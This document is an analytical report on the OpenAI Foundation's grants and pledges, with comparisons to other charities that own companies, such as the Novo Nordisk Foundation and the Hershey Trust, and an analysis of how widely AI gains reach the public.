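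The Foundation set its first deadline in March 2026. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. The $1 billion included early money toward the $25 billion.

The press made this sound firmer. Newsday reported that the Foundation had pledged to "grant out" $1 billion, and *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) described it the same way. But a charity can also invest by buying shares in a biotech startup, lending money to a clinic or hiring its own researchers. If the Foundation spent $200 million in these ways, it could meet its $1 billion target with $800 million in grants, and it might eventually get some of the $200 million back.

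"Expects" is also weaker than "pledged", though the Foundation later called the $1 billion a commitment. The wording may not have mattered much, because the December 2026 reports describe the whole $1 billion as grant commitments.

### Tracing the December figures

Those reports are second-hand. 凤凰网 republished an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cited the New York Times. TMTPost attributed the figures for approvals and payments to the Foundation's tax filing, which can't be right because the filing covers 2025 and the eight months began in April 2026. The figures most likely came from the Foundation, by way of the Times.

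The reported $1 billion is plausible, but the sums announced since April account for at most about two-thirds of it. The Alzheimer's research, health data and hepatitis C programs and the two People-First awards of 2026 come to about $385 million. Adding all the money for jobs and for cities, which the Foundation may not have fully approved yet, brings the total to about $685 million. The other $315 million would have to come from AI resilience, from programs without a sum in the ledger, or from grants larger than their "more than" figures suggest.

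The Foundation reached its March target almost four months early if "invest" means approving grants. If it means paying them, the Foundation probably still had hundreds of millions of dollars to pay by late March 2027. A gap between approvals and payments isn't a bad sign in itself, since a five-year, $100 million research grant might pay $20 million a year, which lets the funder stop if the work goes badly.

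Tax filings are a better check, though a slow one. US charities normally have to list each domestic organization that received more than $5,000 in the year and the amount it received. Those amounts may include money promised but not yet paid, because many charities record a grant when they commit to it. The ledger therefore lists "up to" $41 million as paid for 2025, although EconoTimes reported that figure as the Foundation's grantmaking for the year.

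### Grants for medical research

Most of the money whose purpose and recipients are public is for health. In April, Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was working to finalize more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions that month. He named several collaborators but didn't say how much each would get.

The program has five parts. The Arc Institute will study how brain organoids (small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue) respond to different combinations of genetic and environmental risks. The results will train AI models that help researchers choose the next experiments. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington will use AI to design drug molecules, working with neurologists at Mass General Brigham. A nonprofit called EvE Bio will build open datasets on how drugs act, and the University of California, San Francisco, will look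 for measurable signs of the disease, for example in blood.

The fifth part would test off-patent treatments, such as a shingles vaccine, and make better use of anonymized patient data. Companies have little reason to pay for trials of a treatment that competitors could also sell, so these trials might not happen without charitable money. This is probably the most valuable part of the program for the public, although it depends on AI less than the others do. The drug-design work is riskier. Trefethen notes that almost all of the more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs tested in clinical trials since 2000 failed to work or had unwanted side effects.

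In September the Foundation announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, described three of the projects:

- OpenADMET will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes small drug molecules, and run contests to test whether AI models can predict it. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because this is hard to predict.
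- CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed or shelved drugs and publish them, so that other researchers can avoid repeating the same work.
- The University of North Carolina (UNC) will collect data for personalized cancer vaccines. Vaccine designers now predict a tumor's surface targets from its genetic sequence, and UNC will measure those targets directly across hundreds of tumors, along with the immune system's response to them.

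UNC's cancer center received $40 million, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). That is nearly a third of the announced total. CTD Commons looks like the most uncertain of the three projects, because it depends on companies sharing files they have so far kept private.

Open data could also help companies that sell AI tools to drug developers, including OpenAI. But OpenAI's competitors can use the same data, so the conflict of interest is much weaker than it would be if a grant required recipients to use OpenAI's products.

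The $100 million hepatitis C initiative is different because drugs that cure most patients already exist. The main difficulty is finding infected people and getting them treated. Granted AI's *A $100 Million Bet That the Discovery Was Never the Problem* reports that the initiative is based at the Common Health Coalition, which was founded by insurers, hospitals and doctors' groups. The article is a software vendor's blog post for grant seekers, so the amount needs confirmation from the Foundation or the coalition.

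### Resilience, jobs and public services

AI resilience is the other half of the $25 billion pledge. In March Taylor named three areas to start with. The Foundation would fund research on how AI affects children and what safeguards they need. It would help society detect, prevent and limit biological threats, whether natural or made with AI's help. It would also support independent tests of AI models, stronger industry standards and basic safety research. Taylor gave no separate budget for these areas, so AI resilience has no row of its own in the ledger. Who receives the grants will matter as much as the budget, since funding independent tests of OpenAI's own models would be a better sign than funding only research that doesn't examine them.

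The Foundation committed an initial $250 million to economic work in May. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the money would pay for grants, partnerships and "direct work" by the Foundation's own staff. They planned to fund better measurement of AI's effects on jobs, help for workers who lose income, and research on new ways to share economic gains. The money had no recipients at first, and they set no date for spending it. They expected to announce the first projects later in 2026.

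Their ideas for sharing gains include taxes on exceptional returns and public wealth funds like those in Norway and Alaska. The taxes are a little like the profit caps OpenAI gave up in 2025, which would have sent exceptional profits to the nonprofit. Studying such mechanisms is useful, but it costs OpenAI's investors much less than being subject to one would.

The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial priority programs on its home page, and jobs is not one of them. It may treat the economic work as part of AI resilience, whose head, Zaremba, co-wrote the announcement. In that case the $250 million could also count toward the $25 billion.

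The third priority on the home page is AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, which the Foundation launched on 13 August. The launch post, *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, describes the aim as using advanced AI on problems that people and communities face today. The Foundation announced work on AI forecasting for small farmers on 10 September and on voice technology on 21 September. The home page gives no sums for either.

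On 14 October the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million initiative to help cities improve public services with AI. Organizations working with city governments can propose projects in health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement. First-round proposals were due by 29 November, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Cities Deliver*, so probably no project had received money by early December.

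The OpenAI Foundation's share of the $50 million depends on how the two funders split it, so it shouldn't be credited with the full amount. If each paid half, its share would be $25 million. A Rockefeller affiliate manages the program, so if the OpenAI Foundation transferred its share to that affiliate in December, it could correctly record the money as paid months before any city project received any of it.

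### The People-First AI Fund

The People-First AI Fund is much smaller than the medical programs but reaches many more organizations. It began with a recommendation in a July 2025 report by OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, an advisory panel that had gathered views from more than 500 nonprofits and community experts. The day after the report came out, OpenAI announced an initial $50 million fund for nonprofit and community organizations.

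Nearly 3,000 organizations answered the open call for the first round, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, or about 7 percent, an average of about $195,000 each. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the recipients' work included technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and teaching people about AI.

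The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) calls the response of 3,000 applications "overwhelming", but a commentator quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) had expected more, given the size of the grants, the simple form and the lack of restrictions. Some nonprofits may have stayed away because they distrusted OpenAI. Others may not have heard about the fund or may have had no plans for AI.

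In spring 2026 the Foundation gave the remaining $9.5 million to six recipients. The average grant was about $1.6 million, eight times the average in December. Five of the recipients work in health. They include Dollar For, which helps patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven and hopes to use AI to increase the total debt canceled from $150 million to $1 billion, and Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for about 3,000 approved drugs. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI responsibly. The Foundation linked the December awards to the open call but didn't explain how it selected these six.

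The second round had a new $50 million and narrower priorities. The Foundation took applications from 15 June to 15 July 2026 and announced 163 recipients on 1 October, in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant rose to about $307,000. The groups come from 35 states and Washington, D.C., and most had not received money from the fund before. They work in one of three fields:

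- **Community support services.** JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools to help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction cases.
- **Arts and culture.** The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable.
- **Local journalism.** Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make records of Hawaii's legislature easier to search.

The grants are unrestricted, so recipients can spend the money on salaries or rent as well as on AI. The 2026 round is also "product-agnostic", which means recipients may use a competitor's AI products or none at all. These terms are generous, because many funders pay only for a specific project, and a technology company looking for customers would have reason to require its own software.

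The Foundation still favors applicants interested in AI, though it doesn't require recipients to buy any. A legal aid office that only needs two more lawyers has a weaker application than one that plans to try AI for client intake. The fund may therefore encourage nonprofits to adopt AI, which could help OpenAI and the rest of the industry. But some applicants only had questions about the technology, and the Foundation says it welcomes groups just beginning to consider it.

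### Adding up the money correctly

The UNC grant is counted in several announcements. Its $40 million is part of the $125 million for health data, which counts toward the $1 billion for the year. That $1 billion includes early money toward the $25 billion. Adding the four figures gives $26.2 billion and counts UNC's $40 million four times.

A better total starts with the $25 billion and adds only programs that probably fall outside it. The two rounds of the People-First fund add $100 million. This counts the first $50 million once, although OpenAI announced it in July 2025 and the fund opened in September. The jobs program could add $250 million, the hepatitis C program $100 million and the cities program at most $50 million, depending on how the Foundation classifies them and how it splits the cost with Rockefeller. The announced total is therefore between $25.1 billion and $25.5 billion.

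The company's own giving should be counted separately from the Foundation's. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's for-profit arm offered $2 million in cash for research on AI and mental health, mostly to nonprofits.

Free or discounted products can be useful to the public, but they aren't grants. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* offers American federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses, normally $15 per user per month, and half-price usage. If one million public employees signed up, the licenses would have a list price of $180 million a year, more than the Alzheimer's grants. But the Foundation would have paid nothing, and the agencies would have received no cash. The offer would also cost OpenAI less than $180 million if some of these users would never have paid full price, and it could bring the company new business, since the agencies still pay half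 price for usage.

Comparisons with the Foundation's wealth can also mislead. Its $41 million in grants for 2025 was about 0.025 percent of the $167 billion it held at the end of the year, but it had owned the shares and the warrant for only nine weeks, and it had planned its first $50 million fund before it received the shares. Averaged over the whole year, its assets come to about $30 billion and its payout to about 0.14 percent, which is still tiny but nearly six times the first figure. The $41 million was also more than five times the $7.6 million given in 2024. Giving in 2026 is more informative than either comparison because that is the first full year in which the Foundation held the shares.

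### Are the grants a distraction?

The 2026 article *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* describes two jobs for the Foundation, giving money to charity and acting as a moral compass for the company. The risk is that the first job draws attention away from the second, an objection that more grants alone can't answer.

The distraction argument has some merit, because the company's decisions can matter far more than the grants. At its November 2026 revenue rate, OpenAI takes in about $1 billion a week, roughly as much as the Foundation approved in eight months. A grant to study children's use of chatbots might do less good than one decision to make ChatGPT safer for them. But a charity can both make grants and oversee a company if it has enough staff. The argument is stronger as a complaint about hiring, because there is little sign of staff to oversee OpenAI.

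The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that nonprofit advocates are more broadly uneasy about technology fortunes and the changing priorities of the people who hold them. OpenAI responds that by keeping both shares and control, the Foundation can increase its giving as the company grows. That response does not address whether organizations that want the Foundation's money will feel free to criticize OpenAI.

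The worry that grants might quiet opposition is reasonable, because the People-First fund pays nonprofits, and nonprofits led much of the campaign against the restructuring. This could happen without the Foundation asking anyone to keep quiet. Nearly 2,800 applicants received nothing in the first open call, and those that hope to apply again have a reason not to criticize the Foundation. The fund also pays local newsrooms, some of which may have to report on OpenAI.

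The terms of the grants address only part of this worry. Recipients can choose any product, which is good evidence that the Foundation isn't buying customers for OpenAI. The lack of restrictions on the money is weaker evidence that recipients can speak freely, because "unrestricted" describes how a group may spend a grant, not what it may say in public. The grant to PICO California is more direct evidence, because PICO belongs to a coalition that campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring.

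The small number of returning recipients in 2026 is harder to interpret. If groups rarely get a second grant, those that have already been paid have little to lose by criticizing OpenAI. But if the Foundation starts renewing more grants, its choices will show whether it renews grants to groups that criticized OpenAI as often as to others.

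## Comparing other charities that own companies

Other charities have drawn most of their wealth from one company, and their records can be used to roughly judge OpenAI's arrangement. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey Trust each control a company while owning a minority of its shares. The Lilly Endowment owns a large block of Eli Lilly stock but doesn't control the company. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, gave its wealth to two new foundations in the 1990s.

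### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

Novo Nordisk is the Danish company that makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation held 28.1 percent of the company's shares and 77.3 percent of its votes, according to *Annual Results 2025* from Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company. The foundation's share of the votes is larger because it owns all of the company's A shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. According to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*, the foundation must keep control of both Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, a smaller company that makes enzymes.

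The Novo Nordisk Foundation's assets shrank by a third in 2025, from 1.06 trillion Danish kroner ($160 billion) to 694 billion ($107 billion), mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price fell, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*. Even so, the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists 10.9 billion kroner ($1.7 billion) of new grants, about a third more than in 2024, and 7.7 billion kroner ($1.2 billion) of payments.

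Dividends helped protect the grants. Novo Nordisk stayed very profitable, so Novo Holdings received 15.4 billion kroner from the two companies, up from 13 billion the year before. The foundation also had 238 billion kroner, about a third of its assets, in other investments. The OpenAI Foundation receives no dividends and has almost no other investments. If OpenAI's share price halved, the foundation would have to sell twice as many shares to pay for the same grants.

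The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a weaker model for payout. In 2025 it paid out 1.1 percent of its year-end assets, or 0.7 percent of its assets at the start of the year. That is several times the OpenAI Foundation's rate so far but far below 5 percent. It also owes 26.8 billion kroner on grants it has already awarded, about three and a half years of payments. A large gap between approved and paid grants is therefore normal for a charity that funds long research projects.

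At the end of 2025 the foundation had ten directors, three of them elected by employees of the two companies. Only its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also sat on Novo Nordisk's board, and the foundation acknowledges that even this overlap breaks the group's governance principles. In May 2025, while the company was losing market share, the foundation supported a change of chief executive. In October several company directors announced that they would leave after a dispute over who should be on the board, and in November Sørensen became the company's chair. He intends to leave within two to three years, once he has found a successor.

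This is good evidence that a charity with 28 percent of the shares can control a large company. But the foundation intervened to restore the company's growth, whereas OpenAI's critics want evidence that a charity would use such control when it costs the company money.

### The Hershey Trust

Milton and Catherine Hershey set up a trust for a school for orphans in 1909, and in 1918 Milton gave it his controlling shares in the chocolate company, according to LexPlug's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The trust's voting power comes from Class B shares, which have ten votes each. It held nearly all of them in March 2024, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*. The share counts in The Hershey Company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) imply that Class B makes up 27 percent of all shares and 79 percent of the votes.

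In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell control of Hershey. Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested* reported that they wanted to diversify the $5.9 billion that supported the school and its nearly 1,300 pupils. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company, according to Fortune (2016). Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the possible sale.

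Alumni, town residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the sale, Education Week (2002) reported. Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a judge to block the sale temporarily because it might harm the company's hometown. The trustees then abandoned the sale, and the share price fell back to $65. The judge ended the injunction as moot but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*. No court made a final ruling on whether the sale would have been good for the school.

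In the Hershey case, Attorney General Fisher stopped a very large transaction within weeks, but he was defending a town at least as much as the pupils. The case is therefore weaker evidence than people suggest that a state can protect a charity. California's agreement with OpenAI raises a milder version of this concern, because one of the promises the state obtained was that the company would stay in California.

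The school seems to have done reasonably well since. Blarkad's *HERSHEY TRUST CO* (2026) puts the trust's reported holdings at $11.8 billion in March 2026, nearly all in Hershey shares. That implies the whole company is worth roughly $42 billion, more than three times Wrigley's offer, a gain of about 5 percent a year before dividends. A diversified fund would have grown too, with less risk, so this doesn't prove that Fisher was right.

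Hershey also shows that a charity can control a company and still have trouble running itself. In 2002 the same people made up the boards of the trust company and the school, according to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), so neither board could check the other. In 2016 the trust fired an executive who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and a compliance officer whose letter about the trust's internal feuds had leaked.

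### The Lilly Endowment

The family behind the American drug maker Eli Lilly created the Lilly Endowment in 1937 with gifts of company stock. The endowment's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as separate from the company, with its own board, staff and location. It supports community development, education and religion, with a special commitment to Indiana. It owned 9.8 percent of Eli Lilly at the end of 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy (2026), which is too little to control the company.

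Nearly all of the Lilly Endowment's wealth still depends on Eli Lilly stock. At the $1 trillion valuation the company reached in November 2025, the endowment's 9.8 percent stake is worth $98 billion. Its total assets were about $100 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Stock Surge Boosts Lilly Endowment to $100 Billion in Assets*. The endowment sells shares slowly. PortfolioSavvy's *LILLY ENDOWMENT INC* (2025) reports a sale of $48 million that November, about 0.05 percent of the stake.

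The endowment is a private foundation, so the 5 percent payout rule applies to it. Its assets grew by about $18 billion in 2024, to $79.9 billion, while it paid out $2.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025). Because of that growth, it had to give away nearly $3.6 billion in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before.

Of the four cases, the Lilly Endowment is the best evidence that a payout rule can make a charity give more as its shares rise without forcing it to sell most of them. But the endowment had decades to build the staff to do this, and Eli Lilly's shares trade every day.

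### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California moved much of its business into a new company, WellPoint, and sold some of the shares to the public. Blue Cross kept 80 percent of the company and 97.5 percent of the votes, according to *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated Blue Cross, approved the plan without requiring any payment to charity.

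The department changed its mind in 1994 and decided that the transaction had failed to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million to fund a foundation, but the department refused. Blue Cross eventually agreed to give all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, to The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, according to Consumer Reports (2013).

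The regulator hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on how the foundations should be run, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). An executive search helped choose The California Endowment's board. The foundations received both cash and shares. In April 1998 the California HealthCare Foundation planned to sell 7 million WellPoint shares for about $470 million, which would leave it with 33 percent of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998).

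Critics of OpenAI usually compare the Foundation with the two charities created at the end of the Blue Cross process. The 1993 arrangement is arguably a closer match, since it also left a nonprofit with shares in a company, firm control of the company's board and no set amount to give away. The regulator accepted that arrangement but decided within two years that it was inadequate. OpenAI's Foundation has at least promised $25 billion, but the Blue Cross case shows that a state may reconsider an arrangement after approving it.

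The 80 percent stake in WellPoint is a poor guide to what OpenAI's nonprofit should have received, because WellPoint's outside investors bought their shares in 1993, while OpenAI's had held claims on its profits since 2019. The case is more useful as evidence that a new foundation can spend a meaningful share of its money quickly. The California Endowment paid out $32 million in 147 grants in the first months after it began giving, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. That was 3.6 percent of the $900 million it started with. However, the endowment had cash, and it had far less to give away than the OpenAI Foundation does.

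### Research on foundation-owned companies

Most of the research comes from Denmark, where charities own many large companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2016) found that these companies change owners and replace managers less often than others, borrow less and survive longer. Some of this follows from the foundations' charters, which oblige them to keep their companies. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) later disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the project. This is a reason to want confirmation from researchers with other funding, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

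Foundation-owned companies often do well financially. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) explains that in theory they should do worse, because their directors gain less from higher profits and the companies may find it hard to raise capital. Eldar and Ørberg suggest in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that the type of business matters. Nearly all the companies that charities own for income have strong consumer brands or drug patents, which bring in steady cash, so they might have done well under any owner.

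Danish foundations that owned companies had a poor record of giving until the law changed. A government survey found that 64.4 percent of them gave nothing away in 1982, and that 78 percent of all the foundations' income that year went into building up their own assets. In 1984, Denmark passed a law requiring reasonable distributions. These numbers are old, but they suggest that a charity that owns a growing business won't necessarily give much unless it has to.

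The Danish results on survival and performance apply poorly to OpenAI, which loses money and depends on new investment. The Novo Nordisk Foundation sets money aside to buy shares if its companies raise capital. To keep 26 percent of OpenAI through the March 2026 round, the OpenAI Foundation would have had to invest about $32 billion, more than its entire pledge to health and AI resilience. Its Class N shares give it control without such a purchase, but they don't limit the influence of investors whose money OpenAI needs. Eldar and Ørberg consider that influence the greatest threat to a charity's control.

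### The design choices that differ

The table puts OpenAI beside the four precedents. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey Trust | Lilly Endowment | Blue Cross of California | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | 28% | About 27% | 9.8% | 80%, later passed to charity | 22–24% |
| Power over the company's board | 77% of votes | About 79% of votes | About 10% of votes | 97.5% of votes before the conversion | Appoints every director |
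| Separate boards | One of 10 directors shared | One board for trust company and school (2002) | Yes | New board for The California Endowment | Nine of 11 directors shared |
| Selling shares | Must keep control | Must give notice before selling control | Sells small amounts | One foundation sold in stages | No requirement either way |
| Payout duty | "Reasonable" grants | No 5% rule | About 5% of assets | About 5% for The California Endowment | None |
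| Payout | 1.1% of assets in 2025 | – | At least $3.6 billion due in 2025 | 3.6% in The California Endowment's first months | About 0.2% of assets in eight months of 2026 |
| Main supervisor | Danish Business Authority | Pennsylvania's attorney general and courts | Federal tax authorities | California Department of Corporations | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

OpenAI differs most from other charities that own companies in how much the charity's board overlaps with the company's. Denmark requires at least a third of a foundation's directors to be independent of its founder and the founder's family. Eldar and Ørberg think independence from outside investors matters more, because donors usually want the charity to succeed, while investors may want something else. The OpenAI Foundation does badly on that test too, because it shares directors with the company.

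OpenAI's structure is better suited to selling shares than Novo's or Hershey's, because the OpenAI Foundation can sell its ordinary shares and keep control through its Class N shares. Hershey's trustees could diversify fully only by giving up control, which is why their plan alarmed the town. The Foundation therefore has less excuse for leaving everything in one company. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that once owned a drug company, sold its remaining shares in that company in 1995 and is still one of Europe's largest nonprofits. American limits on private foundations' holdings could force the OpenAI Foundation to make a similar sale, but might also take away its Class N shares.

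Swedish courts have interpreted "reasonable" distributions as 80 percent of a foundation's net income. Such a rule would require almost nothing from a charity whose shares pay no dividends. OpenAI's nonprofit had only $687,000 of investment income in 2024, and 80 percent of that is about $550,000. A percentage of assets, like the American 5 percent rule, would work better for the OpenAI Foundation.

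Even a vague duty can matter if a regulator enforces it. Eldar and Ørberg describe a Danish foundation that had earned large returns for years and given nothing to its beneficiaries. The foundation argued that its companies needed the money because competition was fierce, but the regulator ordered it to make grants anyway. OpenAI could make the same argument. In another case, the regulator objected because a company had distributed only 6 percent of its surplus, half of which went to its foundation's stated purposes.

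Eldar and Ørberg consider state enforcement in the United States weak and infrequent. Hershey and Blue Cross are important exceptions, but in both cases the state responded to a particular transaction. Danish regulators can also step in when a foundation gives too little year after year, which is the more likely problem at the OpenAI Foundation.

### Where the comparison fails

Much of the responsibility for the safety of OpenAI's products falls on the Foundation's own Safety and Security Committee. None of the four other charities was supposed to govern the safety of its company's product. Government regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk's and Eli Lilly's drugs are safe enough to sell, so their charitable owners can concentrate on money.

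Eldar and Ørberg distinguish charities that own companies for income from those that control companies to make them serve a social purpose. They think OpenAI's restructuring moved it toward the income model. But the Foundation still has to both earn income from its stake and make OpenAI serve a social purpose.

Some foundations own companies to promote safety. Det Norske Veritas in Norway and the Lloyd's Register Foundation in Britain control companies that certify ships and energy equipment. But their customers pay for rigorous inspections, so safety and profit conflict less than they might at OpenAI. Both foundations hold all the votes in their companies.

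The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has a more useful arrangement, in which the Patagonia Purpose Trust holds the votes and protects the company's environmental mission, while a separate nonprofit directs 98 percent of the profits to conservation. OpenAI could do something similar by leaving the Class N shares with the Foundation and giving its ordinary shares to an independent charity. The new charity would need its own staff and supervision, and the tax treatment would need careful work. But the directors who decide whether to delay a model would no longer have a grant budget that depends on OpenAI's share price.

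## Measuring how widely the gains are spread

A rise in OpenAI's value benefits the public only when people outside the company gain something, such as money, medicine or legal help. An analyst can measure this by following a fixed sum from the share price to the people who receive it and noting how much is left at each stage.

### Following $100

All of OpenAI Group's owners now hold regular shares that grow in proportion to the company's value, according to Transformer. If the company becomes worth $100 more, the October 2025 ownership split gives the Foundation $26 of the gain, Microsoft about $27, and employees and other investors about $47.

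At first, the Foundation's $26 is only an increase in the estimated value of its shares. The directors have to sell some shares, approve a grant and pay it, and the recipient has to do something useful with the money. The table assumes that the Foundation has a stake worth $190 billion, approves $1 billion of grants a year, sells shares only as needed, and has paid $300 million of each $1 billion approved.

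| Stage | October 2025 split (26%) | After full dilution from the March 2026 round (22.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held as shares | $26.00 | $22.30 |
| Sold and approved as grants within a year | 14 cents | 12 cents |
| Paid to recipients so far | 4 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Approved within a year at a 5 percent payout | $1.30 | $1.12 |

Dilution costs the public about 2 cents in yearly grants for each $100 of new value, while raising the payout to 5 percent would add about a dollar. The Foundation's shrinking percentage stake is therefore usually a smaller problem than its payout rate.

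The table makes a generous assumption, that grants are a fixed share of the Foundation's wealth. So far the Foundation has promised grants in dollar amounts, so another $100 of company value adds nothing to them until the directors decide to give more. OpenAI argues that as the company grows, "so will the nonprofit's resources". The Foundation's shares do gain value that way, but its grants won't necessarily increase. If the stake grew from $190 billion to $223 billion and grants stayed at $1 billion a year, none of the increase would have reached grant recipients.

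Some of the other $74 reaches people beyond a few rich owners. Microsoft's shareholders include pension savers, and governments tax many of the people who sell OpenAI shares at a profit. If half of the $47 went to individuals who sold and paid 20 percent tax, the government would collect $4.70. Even if the Foundation gave away 5 percent of its $26 each year, it would take almost four years to grant that much. Owners can put off the tax by not selling, though.

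Share prices also leave out what people gain from using ChatGPT. That benefit could be larger than any of these sums. But users would get most of it whoever owned the company, so it is weak evidence for this ownership structure.

### The amount per person

The $167 billion in the Foundation's tax filing, divided among the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, would give each a single payment of about $20 and leave the Foundation with nothing. Without the warrant, which nobody can spend, the payment would be about $17. A year of grants at $1 billion comes to 12 cents per person, and a 5 percent payout would be about $1.

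Dividing the same $167 billion among only the roughly 340 million people in the United States would give about $490 each. An article that reports "hundreds of dollars per person" may have switched to counting only Americans.

The average of 12 cents per person is a poor measure of what the money could do for fewer people. With $1 billion, the Foundation could give $500 each to two million very poor people, for many of whom that would be several months' income. This would reach about one person in 4,000, but it would probably do far more good than an equal split.

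### When dividing by heads misleads

Averages can also mislead when a grant pays for something many people can share. The $40 million for the University of North Carolina's open data on cancer vaccines is half a cent per person worldwide. But many laboratories can use the same data without depleting it, so the cost per person is almost no guide to the data's value.

Suppose the data had a 5 percent chance of bringing an effective vaccine forward by a year, and that 200,000 patients would benefit from the earlier date. On average, 10,000 patients would benefit, at $4,000 each. If the chance were 0.5 percent, the cost would be $40,000 each. These figures are invented, but any real estimate would depend just as heavily on a probability that nobody knows.

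The Rural Opportunity Institute, which received a grant from the 2026 community fund, helps rural schools get public money for students' mental health care. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the institute used AI in its back-office work and helped its partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and triple the number of students receiving services. Those results are evidence that the institute is good at its work, but the grant didn't cause them because they came before it.

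If an average grant from that fund, about $307,000, helped 300 more students get counseling, it would cost about $1,000 a student. The work reaches few people, but it is easier to check than the vaccine research because schools can count the students. A small grant like this can also bring in much more public money, though taxpayers then pay for most of the care.

The benefits of open data may not reach everyone, because a company could use the free data to develop a vaccine that only rich health systems can afford. This gap already exists for hepatitis C, which goes untreated in many people despite effective drugs. Measuring how widely a research grant's benefits are spread therefore means considering the likely price of the product as well as whether the data is free.

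### A claim and a gift

People have a claim on money if they can demand a payment by meeting published conditions. If the giver is free to refuse, the payment is a gift. The public has no claim on the Foundation's money. A nonprofit can apply for a grant, but the directors can refuse and owe it nothing.

Alaska invests part of its oil and mineral revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). More than 600,000 people were due to receive it (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026), for a total of at least $720 million. That is less than the Foundation approved in eight months, but each recipient's payment was about 10,000 times the Foundation's 12 cents per person.

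With some exceptions, applicants for Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend must have lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year, spent no more than 180 days away, and not been convicted or incarcerated for a felony that year (KOTZ, *Today is the last day for Alaskans to apply for a 2026 Permanent Fund Dividend*, 2026). Since September 2026, people can also ask the state to review their dividends from earlier years if a court has overturned their conviction. A rejected applicant to a charity has no equivalent right to back payments.

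The amount is much less secure than the right to apply. Justice Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, set out the formula that state law then used:

1. Take 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five years.
2. Set aside half of that for dividends.
3. Divide the result by the number of eligible people.

In 2016 this produced an estimated $1.362 billion, but the governor vetoed about half of it and each resident received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the money should be paid out automatically. Alaska's supreme court ruled against them, holding that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" (quoted in Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*).

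In an earlier case, though, the US Supreme Court struck down Alaska's 1980 plan to pay larger dividends to people who had lived there longer, ruling that it violated equal protection. The courts have therefore protected Alaskans' right to equal treatment but not to any particular amount. Adjusted for inflation, the $1,000 regular dividend in 2025 and 2026 was the lowest since payments began in 1982, Sabbatini reported.

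Unlike the Foundation's beneficiaries, Alaska's residents have a legal right to whatever payment the state approves from its public fund and can vote against politicians who cut it. The fund still doesn't guarantee them an income, as the 2016 veto showed.

### Taxes, public funds and the Windfall Clause

Taxation lets elected legislators choose how the money is spent, and it can cover every AI company at once. But a tax on profits raises little from a company that loses money, as OpenAI does. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on ways to share control of AI and its benefits, raises the concern that taxes may be inadequate if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits. One of the goals it lists is to stop the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag from widening. Ordinary taxes do little about that gap, because the country that collects the money spends most of it at home.

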